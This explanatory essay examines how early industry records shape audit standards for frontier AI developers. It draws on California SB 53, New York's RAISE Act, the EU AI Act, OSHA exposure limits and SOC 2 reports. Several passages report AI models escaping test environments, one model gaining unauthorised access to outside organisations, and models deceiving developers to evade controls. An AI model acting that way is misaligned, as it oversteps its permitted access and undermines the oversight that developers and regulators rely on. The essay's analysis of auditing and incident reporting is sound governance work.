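# How early industry practice shapes the audit standards later applied to AI systems

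## What an audit standard is and how existing records enter it

An audit is a check of a claim about an organisation against a stated benchmark, followed by a report to people who need to rely on the result. Accountants audit companies' financial statements, and national audit offices audit ministries. An audit standard is a set of written rules for what the auditor checks, which criteria and evidence the auditor uses, and how the auditor reports the result. A new industry has no such rules, and the people who write the first set usually begin with the minutes, logs and test reports that firms already keep for their own purposes.

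Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are at that stage now. An Illinois law will require outside audits of the largest of these developers from 2028, but in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for such audits. Older industries went through the same stage, and some still use the wording their first drafters chose.

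### The parts of an audit

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common rulebook of the world's national audit offices, defines an audit as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to decide whether information or actual conditions "conform to established criteria". An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for what is being audited, and the report's users.

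Suppose a supervisor, a public body with power to inspect firms and act on what it finds, requires AI developers to have their release decisions "properly reviewed". The rule applies to three invented firms. At Alder, a committee meets for twenty minutes before each release, and its minutes list who came and what they decided. The committee has never refused a release. At Birch, engineers argue about each release for days in a chat channel, which the company archives, until someone releases the model. At Cedar, two senior engineers spend a week trying to break each new model and have stopped one release in five, but they make their decisions in conversation and keep no records.

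The claim being audited is each firm's statement that it properly reviews its releases. The criterion is the benchmark for judging that claim, here the wording of the rule. Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true, such as Alder's minutes, Birch's archive or the Cedar engineers' interview answers. The auditor also needs a procedure, such as drawing ten releases at random from the past year, looking for the minutes of each, and asking two people who attended whether the minutes match their memory. The auditor then reports the conclusion and the grounds for it to a reader such as the supervisor, the firm's board or the public. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, has a similar list (three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence, a written report) and offers it as a framework for subjects that have no standard yet.

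INTOSAI asks auditors to consider whether a criterion is relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective. "Properly reviewed" is certainly relevant, but it isn't reliable, because one inspector could pass Cedar for the quality of its review and another could fail it for having no paper record. Someone has to replace the phrase with wording that two inspectors would apply the same way. Existing practice enters the standard at this stage, before anyone has visited a firm, because INTOSAI counts "general acceptance" as part of objectivity and includes best practices among the sources of criteria. In an industry without rules, almost nothing is generally accepted except what firms already do.

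Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the firm measures itself and the auditor tests the result. Alder, for example, would declare that all forty of its releases had a committee meeting, and the auditor would look for releases that didn't. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses the criteria and does the measuring. The strength of the conclusion varies too. With reasonable assurance, which is high but never absolute, the auditor states that the firm complies. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for a statement that the firm complies.

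### Inspection, outside audit and internal audit

The word "audit" covers many kinds of work. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk drawing on a review of perhaps hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen warned that loose terms let lawmakers pass a requirement that looks meaningful but produces only box-ticking. Three activities in particular need separate names.

A supervisor's inspection rests on law, so the inspector can demand Alder's minutes and the supervisor can act against Alder if they are missing. An outside audit usually rests on a contract. The firm hires and pays the auditor, who sees what the contract provides for and whose report may go to customers or the public. A firm's own staff carry out internal audit. According to IIA's *State of the Standards Survey*, a page from the internal auditors' professional body, the purpose of internal audit is to give the board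 and management independent assurance and advice. An internal auditor at Alder might tell the board that the committee has never refused anything, and nobody outside the firm need be told.

In banking, one of these activities can examine another. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks and publishes a handbook for its examiners. One booklet in it, *Internal and External Audits* (OCC, 2019), contains procedures for judging whether a bank's internal and external audit programmes are adequate. An examiner may therefore spend much of a visit reviewing audit work that others have done.

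Sources disagree about how much weight internal audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues note that companies sometimes call their internal audit teams "independent", but consider such teams, on their own, too close to the company to give credible assurance. Bogen is less critical because independence trades off against access. An outsider with no ties to Birch can speak freely but may never see the chat archive, while an internal auditor can read every channel, including those the outside inspector was not told about. Internal audit can therefore find things out, but an outside reader still has little reason to trust its findings.

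### One rule, three models

A supervisor with a new mandate has to write audit criteria before it has a tested inspection instrument (the manual, checklist or rating scale that an inspector uses on site). The drafters visit firms, ask what records they keep, and word the criteria so that an inspector could check them against those records. For the release rule, the result depends heavily on which firm the drafters use as a model.

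| Model for the draft | Resulting criterion | Alder (minutes) | Birch (chat logs) | Cedar (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A committee meets before each release and keeps minutes of its decision. | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Birch | Staff discuss each release in writing, and the firm keeps the discussion for two years. | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Cedar | A senior engineer confirms that a review took place before each release. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
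| No firm; the drafters start from the harm | Someone with power to stop the release examines the test results, and the firm records each objection, the answer to it and the reasons for the decision. | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under Alder's wording, the firm with the emptiest review passes while the firm with the most searching one fails. Birch's wording at least lets inspectors see objections, but nobody has to answer them, and engineers who know that inspectors read the channel have a reason to take awkward arguments elsewhere. Cedar gives the drafters nothing to cite except the firm's word, so the criterion requires only a signature, which any firm can supply.

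Everyone would fail under the last wording on the first day. This is less harsh on Cedar than it looks, because Cedar could comply by writing down what it already does, whereas Alder would have to start reviewing its releases.

### Why supervisors start from existing records

Cost is one reason audit standards draw on existing records, and US law requires federal agencies to take it into account. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants information from firms must certify that its request fits, "to the maximum extent practicable", with their "existing reporting and recordkeeping practices". It must also estimate the burden and, where appropriate, run a pilot. An agency that ignored Alder's minutes and created a new form would therefore have to explain why.

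Feasibility and legal defensibility go together, most clearly in the regulation of workplace chemicals. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a notice by the US workplace safety regulator, reviews the agency's history. The law that created the agency gave it two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards by a fast procedure. In 1971 it adopted about 400 limits on chemicals in workplace air, which originated in a professional association's 1968 list, and about 25 more from a standards body. Any later change had to go through full rulemaking, and courts required the agency to show, before tightening a limit, that the existing one left workers at significant risk and that firms could meet the new one, technically and financially.

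In 1989, OSHA issued a rule that tightened 212 workplace exposure limits and added 164 new ones. The agency had surveyed 5,700 firms and discussed more than 2,000 studies. Industry groups and unions challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all of them, partly because OSHA had not shown, industry by industry, that the limits were feasible. That ruling gives a regulator's lawyers reason to prefer a criterion that some named firm already meets.

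The law does allow a supervisor to require more than ordinary practice, though. In an earlier case about lead, another court held that OSHA may "require industry to meet PELs never attained anywhere" if substantial evidence shows that companies could develop the technology by trying in good faith. A firm's existing records are just the easiest way to prove that a requirement is feasible.

Most governments also struggle to build and keep the technical staff that frontier AI requires, as Brundage and colleagues observe. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, add that qualified AI auditors are scarce and that it is unclear whether a system is "good enough" to pass at 50%, 80% or 81%. Industry can fill this gap with its own documents. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, has published an outline of its member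 firms' practices for outside assessments, and an understaffed supervisor could reasonably start there. But the outline says firms bring in outside assessors "where appropriate", and an audit criterion that kept those words would let each firm decide when it applies.

Old records have one advantage as evidence, because they are less likely to have been staged than records that a firm creates to satisfy a new rule. Birch's engineers wrote last year's messages to each other before anyone expected an inspection, so they had little reason to stage them.

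### What the habit risks

Inspectors could end up measuring paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", often without anyone intending to. Alder's minutes are far more legible than Cedar's week of attempted sabotage, and firms will produce minutes once inspectors measure them.

The other danger is that the first draft of a standard stays in place. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access and disclosure as a kind of soft law that shapes what formal oversight can realistically require later. They ask standard-setters not to "lock in immature practices". Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, and it can occur even when everyone concerned knows of a better one.

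The chemical limits fit that definition closely. OSHA itself now calls many of them "outdated and inadequate" for protecting workers' health, but they remain in force. Many large companies have felt obliged to add stricter limits. According to OSHA's 2014 notice, employers and unions broadly agreed that the limits needed updating, but not on how to update them.

The case is an imperfect parallel to the release rule, because a scientific association set the 1968 values on health grounds rather than copying them from firms' files. It is strong evidence that a hurried first text can last half a century, but it doesn't help us judge the quality of texts that drafters take from firms' own records.

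### Weak and strong standards

Four questions sort weak audit standards from strong ones:

1. Who sets the criterion, the firm or someone else?
2. Can the auditor obtain evidence that the firm did not select?
3. Could a firm with ordinary practice fail?
4. Can the standard be raised later?

A standard is strong if someone other than the firm sets the criterion and the answers to the remaining questions are yes. It is weak if the firm sets the criterion and the remaining answers are no. Many standards will fall in between.

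It can be hard to tell who set the criterion in a standard. If the rule is that every firm must follow its own release policy, Cedar can adopt a policy that lets its head of engineering decide on releases, and it will always comply. Faveri and colleagues suggest that policymakers can, at a minimum, require an assessment without prescribing its contents. This gets assessments done and leaves industry room to choose the means, but it also lets the firm set the criterion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and measures of success, but also to check companies against the companies' own stated policies. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an independent body as a safeguard, like those in aviation and nuclear power, so that standards are "not merely common industry practices". Even when a public body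 issues the standard, a firm may have set the criterion, as Alder would have if a supervisor copied its procedure word for word.

The value of the evidence can depend on who picks the sample. If Alder chooses which ten sets of minutes to hand over, the inspector learns nothing about its other releases. An inspector who instead picks ten releases from the list on Alder's public download page can find out whether any of them lack minutes. Brundage and colleagues propose random sampling of logs, comparison of public with private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate reason. They tie this full set of safeguards to their highest levels of assurance, which they consider out of reach for now, but picking ten releases from a public list needs no new technology.

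Whether a firm could fail a criterion depends on the criterion's wording, and readers cannot judge this from pass rates alone. Nearly every firm may meet a demanding criterion because the industry is careful. But if a firm following usual practice could not fail, as with the signature modelled on Cedar, readers learn nothing new from a pass.

Whether anyone can raise the standard later depends largely on procedure. OSHA could adopt its limits quickly but could tighten them only with full proof, so the early limits were likely to stay. The Paperwork Reduction Act both prompts and slows revision, because clearance to demand information lasts at most three years, but any substantial change before then also needs clearance. Manheim and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse because the audited system keeps changing. Within about a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained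 image input and image generation, so a standard fitted to the original product would no longer have sufficed. They conclude that writing fixed standards is "actively harmful" and that a standing board should keep revising the standards.

That goes too far as a general rule, since even OSHA's 1971 list gave workers some protection immediately. A supervisor in a hurry could adopt Alder's wording this year and still be able to tighten it later, provided the text expires on a fixed date and those who want it stricter don't bear the burden of proof alone.

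## Taking stock: the records AI developers keep today

Alder kept minutes, Birch kept chat logs, and Cedar kept no records. Real frontier developers keep many more records and publish some of them. Leading companies began publishing most of these documents voluntarily in about 2023, and lawmakers in California and New York later wrote legal duties based on them. Anyone reviewing these records for an audit standard today is therefore working with documents that have already shaped the law.

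### Documents that developers publish

In a frontier AI framework, a developer's own staff describe how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks of its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Most frameworks set thresholds. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further. An auditor with inside access could check whether staff ran the tests and put the safeguards in place. Checking whether a threshold is set at the right level is much harder, because the company chose it and there is usually no outside figure to compare it with.

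When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, results and safeguards written by the people who built and tested it. Suppose the card gives a failure rate of 3% on a test of dangerous requests. An auditor could recompute that figure from the test logs, but couldn't tell from the card alone whether the developer ran the test once or ran it five times and published the best result. The card may also leave out other tests.

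A few developers also write risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument. Such reports are useful to auditors, who can check each part of the argument. If the conclusion depends on monitoring software catching most misbehaviour, for example, an auditor can ask how much it caught in tests. Auditors will have more trouble finding assumptions that nobody at the company thought to write down.

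Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI counts the Model Spec among the foundations of its governance, along with system cards and testing before release. For a released model, a behavior description is the easiest document to check from outside. If the model is supposed to refuse a certain request, anyone can send the request a thousand times and count the refusals. The count won't show whether the company used the document in training, or how a version that only staff can use behaves.

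### Records that stay inside

Evaluation logs are the raw output of tests: each prompt, the model's answer, the score, the settings and the date. Software writes them automatically, and developers rarely publish more than extracts. They are probably the best evidence a developer has because, like Birch's old messages, they were not produced for an inspector. But a firm can delete them. California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets only one retention period for developers' documents, which requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no period for the logs behind the parts published in full.

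Records of release decisions are private too. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, so some written record of each decision probably exists. An auditor could use it to confirm that a review took place and which test results the group had. If the notes are detailed enough, the auditor could also learn whether anyone objected and how they were answered. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they review risk assessments when deciding to release a model, but not to keep records of individual decisions.

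Developers also use models internally before release, and may never release some of them. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger a public report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. An auditor with the summaries could compare them with internal access logs. The summaries alone would not show how many staff used the model, for what, or with which permissions.

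Incident reports have the narrowest definition of these records. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's reporting form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model's escape from its test environment might therefore go unreported if nobody is hurt. The reports are exempt from public records requests,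 though the state will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

### What two states copied

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security and internal governance. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For up to a month, then, the public version may not be the one that staff are following.

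A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model that gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by putting the information in its system card.

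California's legislature declared in the findings of its AI law that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) graded risks from low to critical. In March 2023, OpenAI also published a system card with GPT-4 that described tests by an outside group.

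New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's clauses almost word for word.

| What companies already did | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks of their own design | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten |
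| Graded risk in tiers (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds" | The same words |
| Published system cards (OpenAI, with GPT-4) | A "system card or model card" can serve as the transparency report | The same words |
| Invited outside testers (OpenAI, with GPT-4) | "Using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" | The same words |
| No settled practice on internal use | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule "specified by the large frontier developer" | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule "agreed upon by the office" |
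| No settled practice on incident deadlines | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

California borrowed mostly form and subject matter from the companies, and New York then copied California's wording. The two states set their own figures where the companies had no settled practice, as with incident deadlines. Otherwise, they adopted the type of document the companies already used and left its contents to the firm. Neither law specifies which tests a developer must run or what result is too dangerous.

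Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed amendment brought the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Within months of California's law, a second state had given up its own draft for one that California had built around company documents. This is an early sign of lock-in, although a uniform rule also helps firms that must obey both laws.

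New York's law is not an exact copy, and it gives the state more room to add requirements. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will administer the law. The office may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, including what developers must disclose after an incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, naming their major owners and a contact person, and pay the office's costs. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes, who had sponsored the amendment, introduced another bill, the New York State Senate *Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, whereas both laws leave those standards to the developers.

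### What makes a developer stop

Both states can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the framework's exact wording matters, especially any conditions under which the company would halt training or release. Neither law requires a framework to include such conditions.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause on its own and made any delay depend partly on where competitors stood. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

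The companies' reports on individual models show how they have applied these rules. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution. To their credit, both companies added safeguards before they had proof that a threshold had been crossed, and both went ahead with the release.

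An auditor could check those safeguards. The clauses about competitors are harder to check, because an auditor hired by OpenAI can see OpenAI's test results but not those of the rival whose conduct supposedly justified an adjustment. Someone drafting an audit standard could address this by requiring that, each time a model reaches a threshold, the firm record the date, the result, what it did next and any exception it relied on.

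### The EU's form and its first requests

The EU has gone further in prescribing what developers write down. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and its Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission explains that all providers can use two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, while the third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under the transparency chapter, summarised in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), providers maintain, disclose and update documentation on each model.

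AI providers can document their models in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. In some fields, they give the number of parameters, the energy used in training and the amount of computation to at least two significant figures. In others, they write short descriptions, with a recommended 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on how and why they made key design choices in training, and 400 on how they looked for unsuitable data. An auditor could check the computation figure against hardware records and bills, but would find it much harder to test 200 words on design choices.

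Tick boxes beside each field on the form show who may see the answer: the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces these rules), national authorities, or companies building products on the model. Providers should give those companies the information marked for them without waiting for a request. Regulators must request the information, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for their task. The form has no field for safety tests, incidents or the decision to release the model.

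The safety and security chapter covers those matters. Providers that sign up to it send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model, including why they consider its risks acceptable. They also have to define who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses best practices from other safety-critical industries to interpret this duty to allocate responsibility and turn it into a detailed checklist. An official body has therefore already drafted something close to an inspection instrument, modeled on practice outside AI companies.

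The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported days earlier that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. A unit of that size will have to rely heavily on documents that companies write.

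On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) puts the number of recipients in the dozens. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with systemic-risk models got additional questions. In September a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

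Accidents had made this more urgent. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident both publicly and to the AI Office, but they think similar incidents may not be reportable in future. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高.

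OpenAI filed no formal report after another incident, involving RubyGems, a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. A firm that files no report may therefore have broken the rule or interpreted it differently, and an auditor could hardly tell which unless the firm had recorded its reasons for not reporting.

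By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, which also included an Anthropic model gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute the question.

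### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering subjects from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and the effects of that use.

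The fall is real but hard to interpret, because the index used new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Each point also shows only that a company disclosed something, so IBM's high score of 95 doesn't establish that its disclosures are accurate or that its models are safe.

The EU form covers data and computing power, two of the weakest areas in the index, in more detail than most other areas. But providers give those answers to regulators on request, so a company could complete the form and still score badly for public transparency. The form matters more than the score for an audit standard, because an auditor with legal access can work from a confidential document as easily as a public one.

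### Whether publishing more makes audits stronger

A firm that has published a statement can't quietly rewrite it after an accident. Outsiders can compare it with the previous year's, and employees can check it against what they know. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California also protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to compare public with private documents depends on firms having published some. On this view, the more firms publish, the more claims a later auditor can test.

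Sceptics reply that companies write published documents that are easy to pass an audit against. The state laws arguably make this worse. A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its own framework, but it can comply by promising less. If Alder's draft said "we test every model for two weeks before release", a cautious lawyer would change it to "we conduct appropriate testing before release". Both versions describe how Alder approaches testing, but an auditor would struggle to show that Alder had broken the second, because "appropriate" is so vague.

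New York's demand for detail tends to have the opposite effect, though two inspectors could apply the phrase "in detail" differently. The EU's experience gives the sceptics some support. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about embarrassing incidents, but the AI Office reportedly still had to use its legal powers to ask for more. This suggests that a supervisor can't rely on what firms choose to publish, although the documents weren't necessarily evasive and may simply have answered other questions.

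The sceptics are right about vague text, but the remedy is to change what firms publish, not to ask for less of it. Publishing more helps an auditor when a statement is specific enough to be false and the firm keeps the record behind it. "We tested the model extensively" is too vague to check. An auditor can check "We ran this test four times in March, and the model failed in 3%, 5%, 4% and 9% of cases" against the logs, if they still exist. Both conditions are easy to meet. A supervisor could require firms to state the number of runs and the model version beside each published result, and to keep the logs for the same five years that already apply to redacted text.

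The table sorts the records by what the laws and the companies' own habits now leave for an auditor to find.

| How well recorded | Subject | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| Well | The firm's stated policy on grave risks | A public framework, with a justification for each material change |
| Well | Basic facts about each model | A public transparency report or system card; for the EU, size, computation and energy figures on request |
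| Well | How a released model should behave | A public specification or constitution at some firms, which outsiders can test |
| Thinly | Test results | Public summaries; complete logs only if the firm kept them and gives access |
| Thinly | Release decisions | A general description of the process; for the EU, reasons for accepting a model's risks |
| Thinly | Internal use of unreleased models | Confidential summaries of whatever assessments the firm made |
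| Thinly | Incidents | Short confidential reports, with narrow or unclear rules on which events count |
| No required record in SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Tests that the firm ran but did not report | Possibly logs |
| No required record in SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Objections to a release and the answers to them | Possibly minutes or chat archives |
| No required record in SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Escapes and near misses below the reporting threshold | Possibly engineers' notes, or a company blog post |

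## Turning practice into criteria: SOC reports on service companies

Once drafters know which records exist, someone has to decide what a firm must show and what standard it has to meet. US accountants have done this for more than thirty years in their reports on service companies, which run payroll, host software or store data for other firms. For SOC 2, their best-known report, the accountants' professional body writes the criteria, and each company designs the controls (its procedures and safeguards) to meet them.

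### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Suppose a chain of shops pays an outside company, Dogwood, to run its payroll. Wages are a large part of the chain's accounts, so its auditor needs to know whether Dogwood's figures are reliable. If Dogwood has 300 clients, 300 auditors might want to visit. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) addressed this problem in Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), under which one auditor would examine Dogwood and write a report for all the others.

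SAS 70 had no list of controls that a service company had to have. Dogwood wrote its own objectives, such as "we pay only people on the client's staff list", and the auditor tested whether Dogwood's controls achieved them. This was reasonable while the readers were other auditors, who would notice if an important objective was missing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made managers of listed companies report on their companies' financial controls, and many more clients started asking their suppliers for a SAS 70 report. Data centres and software hosts advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", though SAS 70 offered no certification and dealt with clients' accounts rather than security. A data centre could get a clean report on objectives that covered only door locks and fire alarms, and a customer could easily mistake that report for a judgement on the centre's defences against hackers.

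In 2011 the AICPA split the work into three kinds of report. SOC 1 kept the original purpose of SAS 70, and companies still write their own objectives for it. SOC 2 is a detailed report on security and related matters, and customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. SOC 3 is a short report on the same subjects that leaves out the auditor's tests and results, and a company can post it on its website.

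For SOC 2 and SOC 3, the AICPA supplied the criteria, now called the Trust Services Criteria. That closed the biggest gap in SAS 70, because a company could no longer keep hacking out of the audit by not mentioning it. According to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), written for the compliance software company Secureframe, the AICPA aligned the current edition, from 2017, with a general framework for internal control in companies. So the accountants also built on existing material, though theirs was a model of a well-run company rather than a data centre's files. Audit firms could comment on the drafts, and PwC did so before the 2017 edition came out, even though its own auditors would apply the criteria.

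### What happens in a SOC 2 examination

Dogwood's managers first write a description of their system, including its services, software, staff, data and procedures. The AICPA has criteria for what the description must cover, and the auditor checks its accuracy. The auditor then uses the description as the reference for much of the later work, so Dogwood is judged partly against its own account of its practice.

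The description includes what Dogwood has promised its customers. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* ties the whole report to the company's own "service commitments and system requirements". If Dogwood promises that its payroll site will be up 99% of the time, the site can be down for about 88 hours a year. A rival that promises 99.99% breaks its promise after 53 minutes of downtime, so a one-day outage could count against the rival but not against Dogwood.

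Managers also choose the scope. The criteria fall into five categories, and only security is required. A company adds availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality or privacy depending on what it has promised customers. Dogwood could leave out privacy even though it holds thousands of people's salaries and bank details. It could also leave out a new product, or "carve out" the controls its cloud provider runs. A careful reader can find these choices in the report, but a customer who asks only whether Dogwood "has a SOC 2" won't learn about them.

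The next step is to define the controls. Fitzgerald counts 61 criteria in the current edition, 33 of them under security. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features an auditor may consider. A company's controls do not have to address every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*; the company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion in all the ways that matter. This step leaves the most room for existing practice, because Dogwood can often just write down what its staff already do and call it a control.

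The managers then sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. In INTOSAI's terms, this makes SOC 2 an attestation engagement.

To test a control, the auditor asks staff how it works, watches them use it, inspects records and sometimes repeats the procedure. To check that Dogwood closes the accounts of people who leave, for example, the auditor might take the year's list of leavers from the personnel system, confirm that it is complete, and pick 25 names. Dogwood doesn't choose the names, which is the strongest part of the examination. But the auditor compares the 25 closing dates with a deadline that Dogwood set.

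The amount of testing depends on the type of report, as Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains to prospective buyers. For Type 1, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed. For Type 2, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year. A company could therefore get a Type 1 report that covers a week-old procedure for departing employees, even if no one has left since it was written.

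The auditor concludes with an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found the description accurate and the controls suitable (and, for Type 2, effective) in all material respects. A serious failing leads to a qualified or adverse opinion. Smaller lapses appear as exceptions in the list of test results, usually without changing the opinion. The auditor gives no score or certificate, but companies commonly treat an unqualified opinion as a pass.

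### Two firms that both pass

One of the security criteria essentially requires a company to remove users' credentials when they are no longer entitled to access, but it sets no deadline. Suppose Dogwood and a competitor, Elm, each lose 60 staff in a year and both go through a Type 2 examination.

| | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Control, as the company wrote it | The leaver's manager files a request, and IT staff close the account within five working days. | Personnel software closes every account within one hour. |
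| Auditor's sample | 25 of 60 leavers | 25 of 60 leavers |
| Slowest case in the sample | Five working days | Three hours |
| Exceptions in the report | None | One |
| Opinion | Unqualified | Unqualified |
| Total time leavers' accounts stayed open in the year | About 240 days, at an average of four days each | Less than three days |

Both firms pass, though former staff had roughly ninety times as much access at Dogwood as at Elm. Elm has by far the better control, yet only its report notes an exception. Its managers could avoid another by changing the deadline for closing accounts from "within one hour" to "within one working day" before the next examination, but accounts would not close any sooner.

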